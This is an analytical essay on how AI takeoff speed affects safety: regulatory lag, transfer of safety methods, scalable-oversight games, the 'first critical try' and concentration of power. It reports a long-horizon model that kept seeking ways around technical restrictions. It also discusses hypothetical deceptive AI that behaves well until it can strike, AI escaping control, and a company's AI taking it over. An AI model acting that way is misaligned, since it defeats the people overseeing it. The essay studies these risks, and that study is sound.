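Lawmakers mostly act after something has happened. The historian Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, cites a paper from the think tank Chatham House which argues that it will take a major crisis to bring about global coordination on AI. He thinks even this is too optimistic. National and state politics can move faster, but AI advances in the meantime. According to Transformer, California had just rejected AI regulation at the end of 2024 and had passed some a year later. In that year the time horizon of the best model METR had tested grew from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, a gain of about 10 points by the rough rule of 5 index points per doubling. Legislators can avoid part of the lag by writing duties that don't depend on a capability level, such as a duty to test each new model before release, though somebody still has to know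 how to test it.

Security engineers also react to problems, since a patch usually fixes a flaw somebody has already found, but they can often do so quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that developers can revise some technical restrictions fast, while other responses need testing and coordination, but they don't measure how long either takes. Some restrictions also don't require forecasting AI capabilities. For example, an AI system with read-only access to a database can't directly alter it, however capable the system becomes, though it may find other ways to do harm.

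A simulation suggests how much restrictions of this kind could help. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for new technologies by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents choose better, but their tests take just as long. In a purely digital setting, a "superintelligent" agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred steps required slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. When each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even an agent that always chose the best test needed about 95 times as long to finish.

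A jump in intelligence need not cause an equal jump in what AI can do to the physical world. If a dangerous use needs eight months of laboratory work after the capability appears, defenders who take eight months to react can still be in time. Luuk says this protection is weakest in purely digital domains, which is where the security engineers work. He also doesn't dispute that a capable system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure without any new technology.

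People who test models design their tests ahead of time, but their results describe models that already exist. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, gives a date of 19 May for the Frontier Risk Report covering February and March 2026, seven weeks after that period ended. If AI gains 15 points a year, it gains about 2 in seven weeks, and at 30 points a year it gains about 4. These gaps are small compared with those in lawmaking, but publishing a report does not by itself put a safeguard in place.

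In labour markets, the relevant speed is how fast employers adopt AI, which can be far slower than progress in AI's capabilities. Sebastian Mallaby makes this distinction in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, where he says that the frontier is moving extremely fast but companies will take a while to reorganise around it. Smith's July 2026 Noahpinion post, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, found that AI hadn't significantly disrupted employment, despite its progress. Workers often need years to retrain, and slow adoption gives them some of that time.

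Smith's November post gives a reason not to rely on this. Employers tend to adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and its effect on productivity is then rapid and brief. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls such bursts "little local Singularities". If he is right, accountants or translators could face a sudden change while the index rises in a straight line, and they could not tell from a forecast of the index which year to expect it. This is the best support for his view that steady progress is dangerous enough. But the threshold at which AI becomes useful enough to adopt differs between jobs, so steady progress spreads the bursts over time. A 40-point jump could take AI past many thresholds at once, leaving people who lost their jobs with fewer other occupations to move into.

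### Safeguards for systems that don't exist yet

Even when progress is steady, forecasting solves only part of the problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that rapid AI progress could bring, from new weapons to the rights of digital beings, and argues that people probably won't handle many of them well unless they prepare in advance. Some of this preparation needs only a rough forecast. Governments can draft laws and hire experts without knowing exactly what AI will be like in two years. Other work, such as testing a safeguard on a new model, has to wait until the model exists.

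The tests may not exist yet either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observed in May 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's AIs, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough for them. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem, but even if it correctly predicts that a future model will complete month-long tasks, it can't show whether that model will get past a particular monitor. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a test may leave out the tools and permissions a model will have in real use, so some testing has to wait until both the model and the setup it will be used in exist.

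In the response-lag model, suppose that six months of the eight-month lag are preparation, which defenders can do ahead of time, and two are testing on the finished AI model. A perfect forecast removes only the six months of preparation. The two months of testing still leave a gap of 2.5 points if progress is 15 points a year, or 5 points if it is 30. Steady speed is therefore dangerous even when defenders forecast it perfectly, and how dangerous depends on how much of the lag is testing.

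A surprise doubling from 15 to 30 now raises the gap from 2.5 points to 12.5, and the gap falls back to 5 once safeguards for the new pace arrive. Of the 10 extra points at the peak, 2.5 come from the higher speed and are permanent, while 7.5 come from the surprise and are temporary. If testing took six months and preparation took two, 7.5 points would be permanent and 2.5 temporary. So Smith's claim is closest to the truth where people can do little until they have the model.

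A developer can close the remaining gap for the public by holding a model back until the tests are done. That doesn't protect against what the model might do inside the company, where staff may already be using it. Holding the model back also works only if two months of testing is still enough. If a new model is so different that the old tests no longer work, researchers first have to invent new ones, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

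## Do safety methods still work after a sudden gain in capability?

Researchers develop most safeguards on an AI model they already have, and then have to find out whether the safeguards still work on a stronger one. The response-lag model leaves out this step, because in it a safeguard works as soon as it is ready.

### Learning from one model to protect the next

The usual way of making AI safe is a loop. Developers test today's model and record how it misbehaves. They change its training, or add monitors and restrictions, until those failures become rare. They apply the improved methods to a slightly stronger model and test again, since some fixes will have stopped working and new problems will have appeared. Then they use the stronger model in the next round, for instance to search for faults or monitor other models.

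OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company relies on this loop. OpenAI used to imagine AGI arriving in a single sudden jump. Developers could practice for that jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, so OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and people can learn from each one by using it.

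Critics objected to this change of view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought the post made OpenAI more inclined to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what "continuous" meant, and objected that the plan relied on unproven assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

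*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one turn of the loop at OpenAI that year. A model built to work on its own for long periods misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models had given up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By OpenAI's account, the loop worked, but only after the old tests had failed, and the company could recover from those failures.

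The essay *takes on takeoff* lists ways a sudden jump in capability can undermine safety work. Methods that worked before the jump may stop working after it, and earlier research may not apply, because the new system differs in kind. Earlier successes may also give people a false sense of security. A jump also breaks any method that relies on one AI supervising a slightly smarter one, because the new model is much smarter than its supervisor.

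Fast progress leaves every stage of the loop in place but gives developers less time for each one. Suppose one full turn takes four months. AI then gains 5 index points per turn at 15 points a year, and 20 points per turn at 60 a year. At the faster rate, developers who won't wait for a turn to finish rely on lessons from a model 20 points weaker, much as they would after a 20-point jump. But they could still stop and study the intermediate models, which wouldn't exist after a real jump. OpenAI describes some of this pressure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, where it names rapid progress in its internal research as one reason stronger safeguards had become more urgent.

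### Continuous in what?

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has been more precise than OpenAI about the kind of smoothness it needs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out its plan and the assumptions behind it. One is "approximate continuity", by which they mean that general capability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with the inputs to AI development, such as computation, data and research effort. If I(t) stands for all the inputs at time t, then capability is C = g(I), and speed is

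C′ = g′(I) × I′

Approximate continuity rules out large jumps in g, but it doesn't restrict I′, the rate at which inputs grow. Shah and colleagues leave that rate open because they find it plausible that AI will automate AI research. Research effort could then grow so fast that capability seems to jump over calendar time, even though g stays smooth. They add in a footnote that they would also count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, since its implications would be similar. But the acceleration must be relative to inputs, so a sudden increase in automated research would not violate the assumption.

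The assumption lets developers plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave stronger ones for later. For example, they can strengthen a model's containment before it becomes able to escape. Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete.

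Safety methods can tolerate some sudden gains if these are limited in size, frequency and breadth. A model shouldn't go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step, because the most worrying harms require complex plans, which need reliable performance. Surprises should be rare enough for emergency efforts to deal with them at reasonable expense. A gain should also stay within a narrow skill, since a model that improves at only one thing will probably still lack other abilities that a dangerous plan needs. An overall jump on a broad measure such as the ECI would violate this last condition.

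New ways of using an existing model can also cause trouble. If people outside the company find a technique that makes a released model much more capable, many users may suddenly have abilities that nobody has tested for safety. This can happen without any change in the inputs that the developer measures.

### Counting work instead of months

To judge whether safety work is keeping up, Shah and colleagues propose counting the cognitive labour that goes into analysing and preparing for each advance, including the labour of AI systems. Measured this way, an advance that breaks the trend over calendar time may look much closer to normal.

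Suppose AI capability gains 15 index points a year while safety researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of work, or about 67 per point. Progress then speeds up to 60 points a year. If AI assistants raise annual safety work to 4,000 researcher-years, there are still about 67 per point, and by this measure safety work has kept pace. If they raise it only to 2,000, there are about 33 per point, and safety work has fallen behind. This parallels the earlier result that the hazard depends on how much people learn per unit of capability, with safety labour in place of learning.

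Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They find the longer term hard to predict. If AI turns out to help capabilities research much more, they say, developers may need to invest more in applying it to safety.

Labour is a better yardstick than the calendar, but it leaves out the time that safety work takes however many researchers there are. Take the earlier safeguard that needs six months of preparation and two of testing. If AI does the preparation ten times as fast but can't shorten the testing, the safeguard takes 2.6 months, only about three times as fast as before. If AI progress has become ten times as fast, at 150 points a year, it covers 32.5 points during those 2.6 months, compared with 10 during the original eight. (Capabilities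 research has its own waiting times, so a tenfold speedup may be hard to reach.)

Companies may also fail to use the safety labour they have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap, because it changes both how much oversight is needed and how much companies can provide. But a company that can oversee its research may still decide that doing so costs too much, or neglect to do it. Counting the company's available safety labour would then overstate how well prepared it is.

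AI labour also has to be trustworthy. Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers may replace human ones before anyone builds superintelligence, so each generation of AI would help align the next. They call this *bootstrapping* and stress that it needs AI that really tries to do the job well. Monitors and access controls may stop an untrustworthy model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it try its best at safety research, and sabotaged research might be hard to detect. A jump is dangerous here because developers could need a model as a research assistant before they have good reason to trust it.

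### Overseeing a stronger model in small steps

In one form of bootstrapping, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They compared the models using Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating and separate ratings for attacking and defending in each game.

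They used these ratings to calculate how often overseers would succeed against a model 400 general points above the first trusted model, assuming the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
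| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time.

Their formula also shows when a jump matters. In a simple version, where general ability helps both sides equally, let *a* be the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, and let *s* be how many points stronger the overseen model is. The overseer's chance of success is

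p = 1/(1 + 10^((s − a)/400))

and the chance for a whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. Take a = 700 and a final model 1,000 points above the first trusted one. With five steps of 200 points, the chain succeeds 76% of the time. If the middle models never exist, so that developers have to take steps of 200, 600 and 200, it succeeds 57% of the time. A single leap of 1,000 succeeds 15% of the time.

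If the overseer has no advantage (a = 0) and the final model is 400 points stronger, the method succeeds 9% of the time with a single leap and 6% of the time with two steps of 200 points. Smooth progress helps this method only if the overseer starts with an advantage. Otherwise each extra step adds another chance to fail, and a jump makes little difference because the method is likely to fail either way.

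In three of the four games, Debate, Mafia and Wargames, better general ability helped overseers more than their opponents, and extra steps became more useful as the gap widened. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked at all. Two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and beyond that a single step was best. These results come from simple games and long-outdated models. The attackers were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and the chain calculation treats each step as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the real danger, but the comparison between short and long steps is still useful.

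Engels and colleagues also show how risk adds up over repeated attempts to oversee stronger systems. If each attempt has a probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, and there is one attempt every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With p = 5%, that chance falls to one half after 13.5 attempts, which takes almost seven years at one attempt every six months and about three years and five months at one every three. Faster progress shortens the time to reach one half but doesn't change the number of attempts, unless haste also raises p.

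### What carries over between today's models

Researchers have also moved a safety tool directly from one model to another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) did this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether it is dealing with something harmful. Normally, each new model needs a new probe and fresh examples that people have labelled. Here, researchers ran both models on the same texts and used a mathematical mapping between their internal activity to apply the old probe to the new model without any new labels.

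The success measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes transferred to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.763 with about 5,000 pairs of matching activity, and 0.873 with 76,000 pairs from roughly 21,000 different texts. The transferred probes often did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples, which could save a lot of time when models arrive quickly. But researchers can only make the mapping once the new model exists, and a probe that scores 0.873 still makes many mistakes.

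*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) went beyond detection and changed how models behaved. It extracted a "safety vector", a direction in a model's internal activity associated with safe behaviour, from each of two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Strengthening either model's activity along the other's vector made it safer on standard tests, without a significant loss of usefulness. The smaller model even became safer with the larger one's vector than with its own. AI safety is harder when developers understand the weaker model and have to control the stronger one. Transfer from the smaller model to the larger also worked here, but the two models are closely related, and the method requires their internal activity to have the same number of dimensions. A new kind of model after a sudden gain in capability might not meet even that condition.

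These results count against the idea that every new model makes old safety work useless. However, none of the models studied could have taken control from its developers, and some people think the only case that really matters is a model that could.

### The first try that counts

A developer might complete the loop fifty times, always in small steps, with every model too weak to seize control. No test of those models could show what a model does when it has that option. The fifty-first model might be only slightly more capable and yet be the first that could succeed. If it does, the developer won't get another turn. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try", and it is the strongest argument against relying on smooth progress, because it doesn't require a jump in capability.

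A deceptive AI would make the problem worse. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon it wants. Its best plan is to behave well for the year this takes. Its ability rises smoothly, but people see a year of good behaviour followed by a catastrophe. Testing during that year might even make them more confident that the AI is safe.

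Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, adds in *A central AI alignment problem* that capability will probably generalise to new situations more readily than alignment. He expects some AI to become good enough at general reasoning to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not generalise along with its abilities.

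Soares explains this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire were good enough for that purpose. Once humans could reason about this, they didn't make leaving descendants their goal, but invented contraception and kept the pleasures. Likewise, many different kinds of training teach an AI to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, but Soares sees nothing that pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers intended. An AI that learned to accept being switched off in video games might later understand that being switched off would prevent it from getting what it wants.

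Soares concedes that his view is hard to test in advance. He says he won't take good answers to moral questions as much evidence that alignment is easy, and admits that people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it's too late. He is honest about this, but it means that decades of encouraging results might hardly count, which is a lot to ask of people who have to decide what to do in the meantime.

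The AI researcher Steven Byrnes reviews this dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, including the opposite claim that alignment generalises further than capability. Its supporters point out that language models understand human wishes well, and that developers can describe what they want in far more detail than evolution could. One reader replies to Byrnes that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, there is good reason to expect methods that work on one to work on the next. Byrnes answers that the crucial change hasn't happened yet. Humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by building up and correcting their own knowledge. He thought the AI of early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, and that nobody could learn from it how alignment would hold up in an AI that could.

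Byrnes would bet that the turn happens more gradually than overnight, perhaps over a couple of years, but he expects people to waste most of that time. On his view, then, the danger comes from a new kind of learning, and a slower transition would help only if people used the time.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that dangerous abilities, like others, will appear in weaker forms first. In the debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* recounts, he responds to the claim that AI will suddenly improve itself by saying that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will exist before AI that is great at it. People could then watch systems slightly below human ability, see how they respond to safety methods and get governments involved, without needing every part of the solution ready in advance.

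Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans. It involved roughly the same increase in the number of neurons as the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, yet only the later step led to science and control of the planet. Christiano finds the example awkward, but thinks it is misleading. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so some simple improvements may have gone unused for a long time. AI companies try hard to make their systems useful, so if a trivial change made a product ten times better, somebody would probably have made it already.

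Yudkowsky grants that developers, unlike evolution, are aiming at general ability, and that this should change the shape of the curve. But he doesn't accept that this must produce a nearly human AI with a nearly human effect on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, without any selection for nuclear engineering.

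Christiano's argument against sudden jumps is convincing, since companies have strong reasons to look for easy improvements. It is less convincing about the first critical try. Smooth progress makes the last safe model very similar in ability to the first dangerous one, and provides capable AI to help study both. But similar ability doesn't guarantee similar behaviour if the stronger model has a reason to act differently. To find out whether it does, developers would need evidence about its motives, for example from its internal activity or from tests in which it wrongly believes it could take over. Smooth progress gives them more time and better tools to find such evidence.

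### Who works on which problems

The pace of takeoff also affects who will do the research. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI taking over never becomes much more obvious than it is today. People who already worry about it would therefore have to do most of the alignment research, and finish it before the dangerous systems arrive.

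In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first show up in weaker systems that companies want to sell. When products fail and customers complain, many more engineers start working on the problems. Shlegeris describes today's safety researchers as collaborating across time with these later engineers, who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. To choose a useful project, today's researchers then have to predict what will be obvious to whom, and when.

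He came to think that companies would use simple versions of several well-known safety proposals anyway. When developers train a system to answer questions, for example, they will use existing systems to help check the answers. Researchers can add more by finding out where such methods stop working. OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model fits this view, because the failures were a nuisance in ordinary use, so the company had its own reasons to fix them.

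Companies have much less opportunity to learn from a problem that appears only when an AI is able to take control. Even in a slow takeoff, no earlier product will have failed in quite that way and led customers to complain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first critical try, this is the kind of problem Shlegeris advises looking for, one that industry will miss.

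## Does sudden progress hand one developer or state decisive power?

An AI could be dangerous because its developers can't control it, or because it obeys them and makes them far stronger than everyone else. Bostrom calls the extreme case of such strength a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. A company, a government or an AI that neither controls could hold this advantage, and might choose not to use it.

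### How far ahead is far enough?

If two developers follow the same path at a steady pace, one some months behind the other, the capability gap between them is

gap = lead × speed

If AI gains 15 index points a year, a developer or state with a six-month lead is 7.5 points ahead. The same lead puts it 15 points ahead at 30 points a year, and 75 points ahead at 150. Doubling the speed of progress widens the gap as much as doubling the lead would, and either can happen without a sudden jump in capability.

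A jump creates a gap whatever the earlier lead was. If two developers are level and one makes a 40-point jump, the other is immediately 40 points behind. The gap lasts until the rival repeats the jump.

In an intelligence explosion, the capability gap between developers grows even if the leader's lead in time stays the same. In the example where each 15 points take half as long as the last, a rival six months behind is 15 points back at month 18, 34 points back at month 22.5, and 47 points back about three weeks later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in this sort of case, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

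It is much less clear how large a lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, contrast two possibilities. AI at some level might defeat everyone below that level, so even a tiny lead would be enough. Or the leader might have to be far ahead, say at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. They find the second possibility plausible, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better AI can't produce overnight, especially while robotics advances slowly. The leader would then have to stay ahead long enough to build them.

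The atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to use a large technical advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

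### The case for needing a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives the older view that a decisive strategic advantage "arguably" requires some large discontinuity, so the case for planning around such an advantage depends on how likely a discontinuity is. AI Impacts looked for single advances equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate. It verified around five in the history of technology and knew of several other likely cases. It found no convincing reason to expect AI to differ from other technologies, though it considers the question open.

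Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, as quoted in a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, though he is often read as thinking a fast takeoff was necessary. He thought an intelligence explosion could move the leader ahead of the rest.

A sudden jump makes concentration of power more likely. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the disagreements about takeoff, reasons that one project will presumably make the jump first, so that project will at first have the most powerful AI. If progress is continuous, the outcome depends on factors such as how expensive it is to enter the field and how easily rivals can imitate the leader, and even an intelligence explosion could speed everyone up equally.

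In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano argued that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Another reader objected that the project might only need to overpower armies or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. He made an exception for abrupt changes. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

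### Kokotajlo's argument for a continuous route

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. The comparison overstates the advantage a little, because an army sent back 30 years would soon run out of fuel and spare parts. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then.

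Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought such a lead could survive the takeoff, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that won't speed up nearly as much as AI research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet", keeping their own discoveries secret and using everyone else's while they lived on money from investors or governments. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world.

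One step in his scenario is inconsistent. A one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to reach his 30-year mark, progress would have to be 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a head start measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars speed up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of their acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both, the distance barely grows, and the lead shrinks to a fraction of a second. An AI company's lead shrinks in the same way if most of its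 progress comes from discoveries that its rivals can use too.

We can put numbers on this with a version of his toy model, in which each project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has. Let *s* be the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own secret discoveries. If the overall pace rises *m*-fold, the head start in ideas is multiplied by m^s and the lead in time by m^(s−1). For a developer that starts six months ahead while the pace rises tenfold, this gives roughly the following:

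| Share of progress from the leader's own secrets | Head start in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 18 days |
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 23 days |
| 30% | 2 times | 36 days |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 58 days |
| All | 10 times | 6 months |

When a reader asked, Kokotajlo said that a decisive advantage might depend on the head start in ideas instead of the lead in time. His own rule implies this, since 30 years at the old pace and three years at ten times that pace contain the same amount of progress. If so, a developer whose lead in time shrinks could still gain a decisive advantage, but its head start in ideas has to grow a great deal. If the pace rises a hundredfold, a company that begins three years ahead builds a head start worth 30 years of progress at the old pace only if half its progress comes from its own secrets. If it begins one year ahead, the share has to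 be about 74%.

Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The toy model is less favourable to the leader unless the other companies also keep secrets. If they publish only a third of their work, the leader's own discoveries make up 56% of the research it can build on. So a takeoff without a sudden jump could concentrate power, but mainly if companies keep a lot of their research secret.

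Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo, however, expects a company to gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and trickery rather than war. He thinks the company's own AI will probably have taken it over by then.

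### How rivals catch up

So far, more money and computing power haven't produced a lasting lead in AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Yet the gap in capability didn't last, chiefly because developers learned to get much more out of each chip. This is good evidence against a simple link between spending and power, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which AI would do much more of the research itself than it did in 2024.

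Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways followers can catch up with a leader. If additional computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than following it. Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training their own model on a better model's answers, or steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months.

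Stealing a model closes more of the gap after a sudden jump than during fast, steady progress. If a company makes a single 40-point jump and then progresses slowly, a rival who steals the new model closes the whole gap. But if the company is gaining 150 points a year, a month-old copy is 12.5 points behind, and the thief needs the skill and computing power to improve it just as quickly to keep up. In both cases, theft spreads power more evenly by giving more groups a dangerous model.

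Other kinds of diffusion might stop when they matter most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2025 researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models had open weights, which anyone could download. They take this as a sign that no real race to AGI was under way. In a real race, governments and companies would have strong reasons to stop researchers from moving and developers from releasing weights.

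A rival that can't catch up might try to hold the leader back with cyberattacks or missiles, either of which could halt work at a data centre almost at once. But it would have to see the threat in time, and a sudden jump might give it no warning. Gradual acceleration gives it both a warning and a motive to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that writers on international relations since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting shifts of power, as a cause of war. It also raises the concern that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. States could go to war even if no one was about to gain a decisive advantage.

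An intelligence explosion might put the leader too far ahead for imitators to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This gives self-interested countries a good reason not to race, but the AI itself could still come to dominate the world.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

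Rivals and governments mostly judge a company by the models it has released. If the company uses each model internally for four months before release, its public models trail its best by 5 points when AI gains 15 points a year, by 10 points at 30 a year, and by 50 points at 150 a year. Faster internal progress therefore hides more of a company's capabilities from outsiders, even if the release delay stays the same. Anthropic's change of pace, for example, wasn't visible from its public models alone.

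Acceleration also gives companies a reason to release less. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* predicts more secrecy when a project gains more by using an innovation itself than by selling it. That is likely if the innovation is an AI that speeds up the company's own research. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so more of the company's progress would come from its own secrets. In the toy model, faster progress leads to a larger head start because of those secrets.

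Progress that looks like a jump from outside may have been continuous inside the company. If a developer's models gain 60 points a year and it releases nothing for eight months, the public sees a 40-point jump. An inspector with access to the internal models could have warned other people before the release.

### Why liability may come too late

Companies are normally under outside pressure to make their products safe, because customers may avoid unsafe ones, courts may award damages, and regulators may step in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers and courts may have little influence on a company after a sudden jump in capability. In their example, a company that was suddenly more than a decade ahead in tools for cyberattack and defence could undermine its competitors or seize resources, and its profits would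 no longer depend much on satisfying customers.

Courts would also have trouble, because they can hold a company liable only if the accident isn't catastrophic, the law has kept up with the technology, and somebody can enforce the judgment. A company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. Askell and colleagues conclude that after a jump, measures taken before an accident, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than penalties imposed afterward.

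They add in a footnote that fast continuous progress could have the same effect, even if no company is far ahead. By the time a lawsuit ends, the company may have replaced the disputed system several times. Speed also weakens voluntary cooperation. When companies expect to deal with one another for many years, each has a reason to keep its promises, because the others can retaliate if it doesn't. If the contest may be over in a year or two, a company that breaks a safety agreement has much less to fear.

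A large lead does help safety in one way, because the company in front can slow down without being overtaken immediately. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the greatest risks in a tight race and says that every month of lead will matter for safety. But the leader has to choose to use those months for safety, and after a jump its customers and the courts may be unable to make it do so.

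## What can go wrong when progress is gradual?

Most of the arguments so far are for gradual progress. It lets developers test each model before they build the next, and makes it harder for one company to get far ahead of the others. But these advantages only help if people act on what they see, and gradual change can make them less likely to do so.

### Getting used to it

People judge a new AI system against the ones they already know. When a slightly better model comes out, a few people worry, nothing terrible happens, and within months the model seems normal. People then compare the next model with that one. Over time, AI can move far beyond anything they would once have accepted, without any single step making them object.

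*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports MIRI's call for a halt to frontier AI development, gives examples from military technology of gradual progress that drew little attention. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, yet the press covers such assaults as defence-industry news. The US military began developing its Maven targeting system in 2017, and about 80,000 people now use it. Image-recognition models made targeting ten times as fast, and language models then made it five times faster again. If all this had happened in one week, many more people would probably have heard of it.

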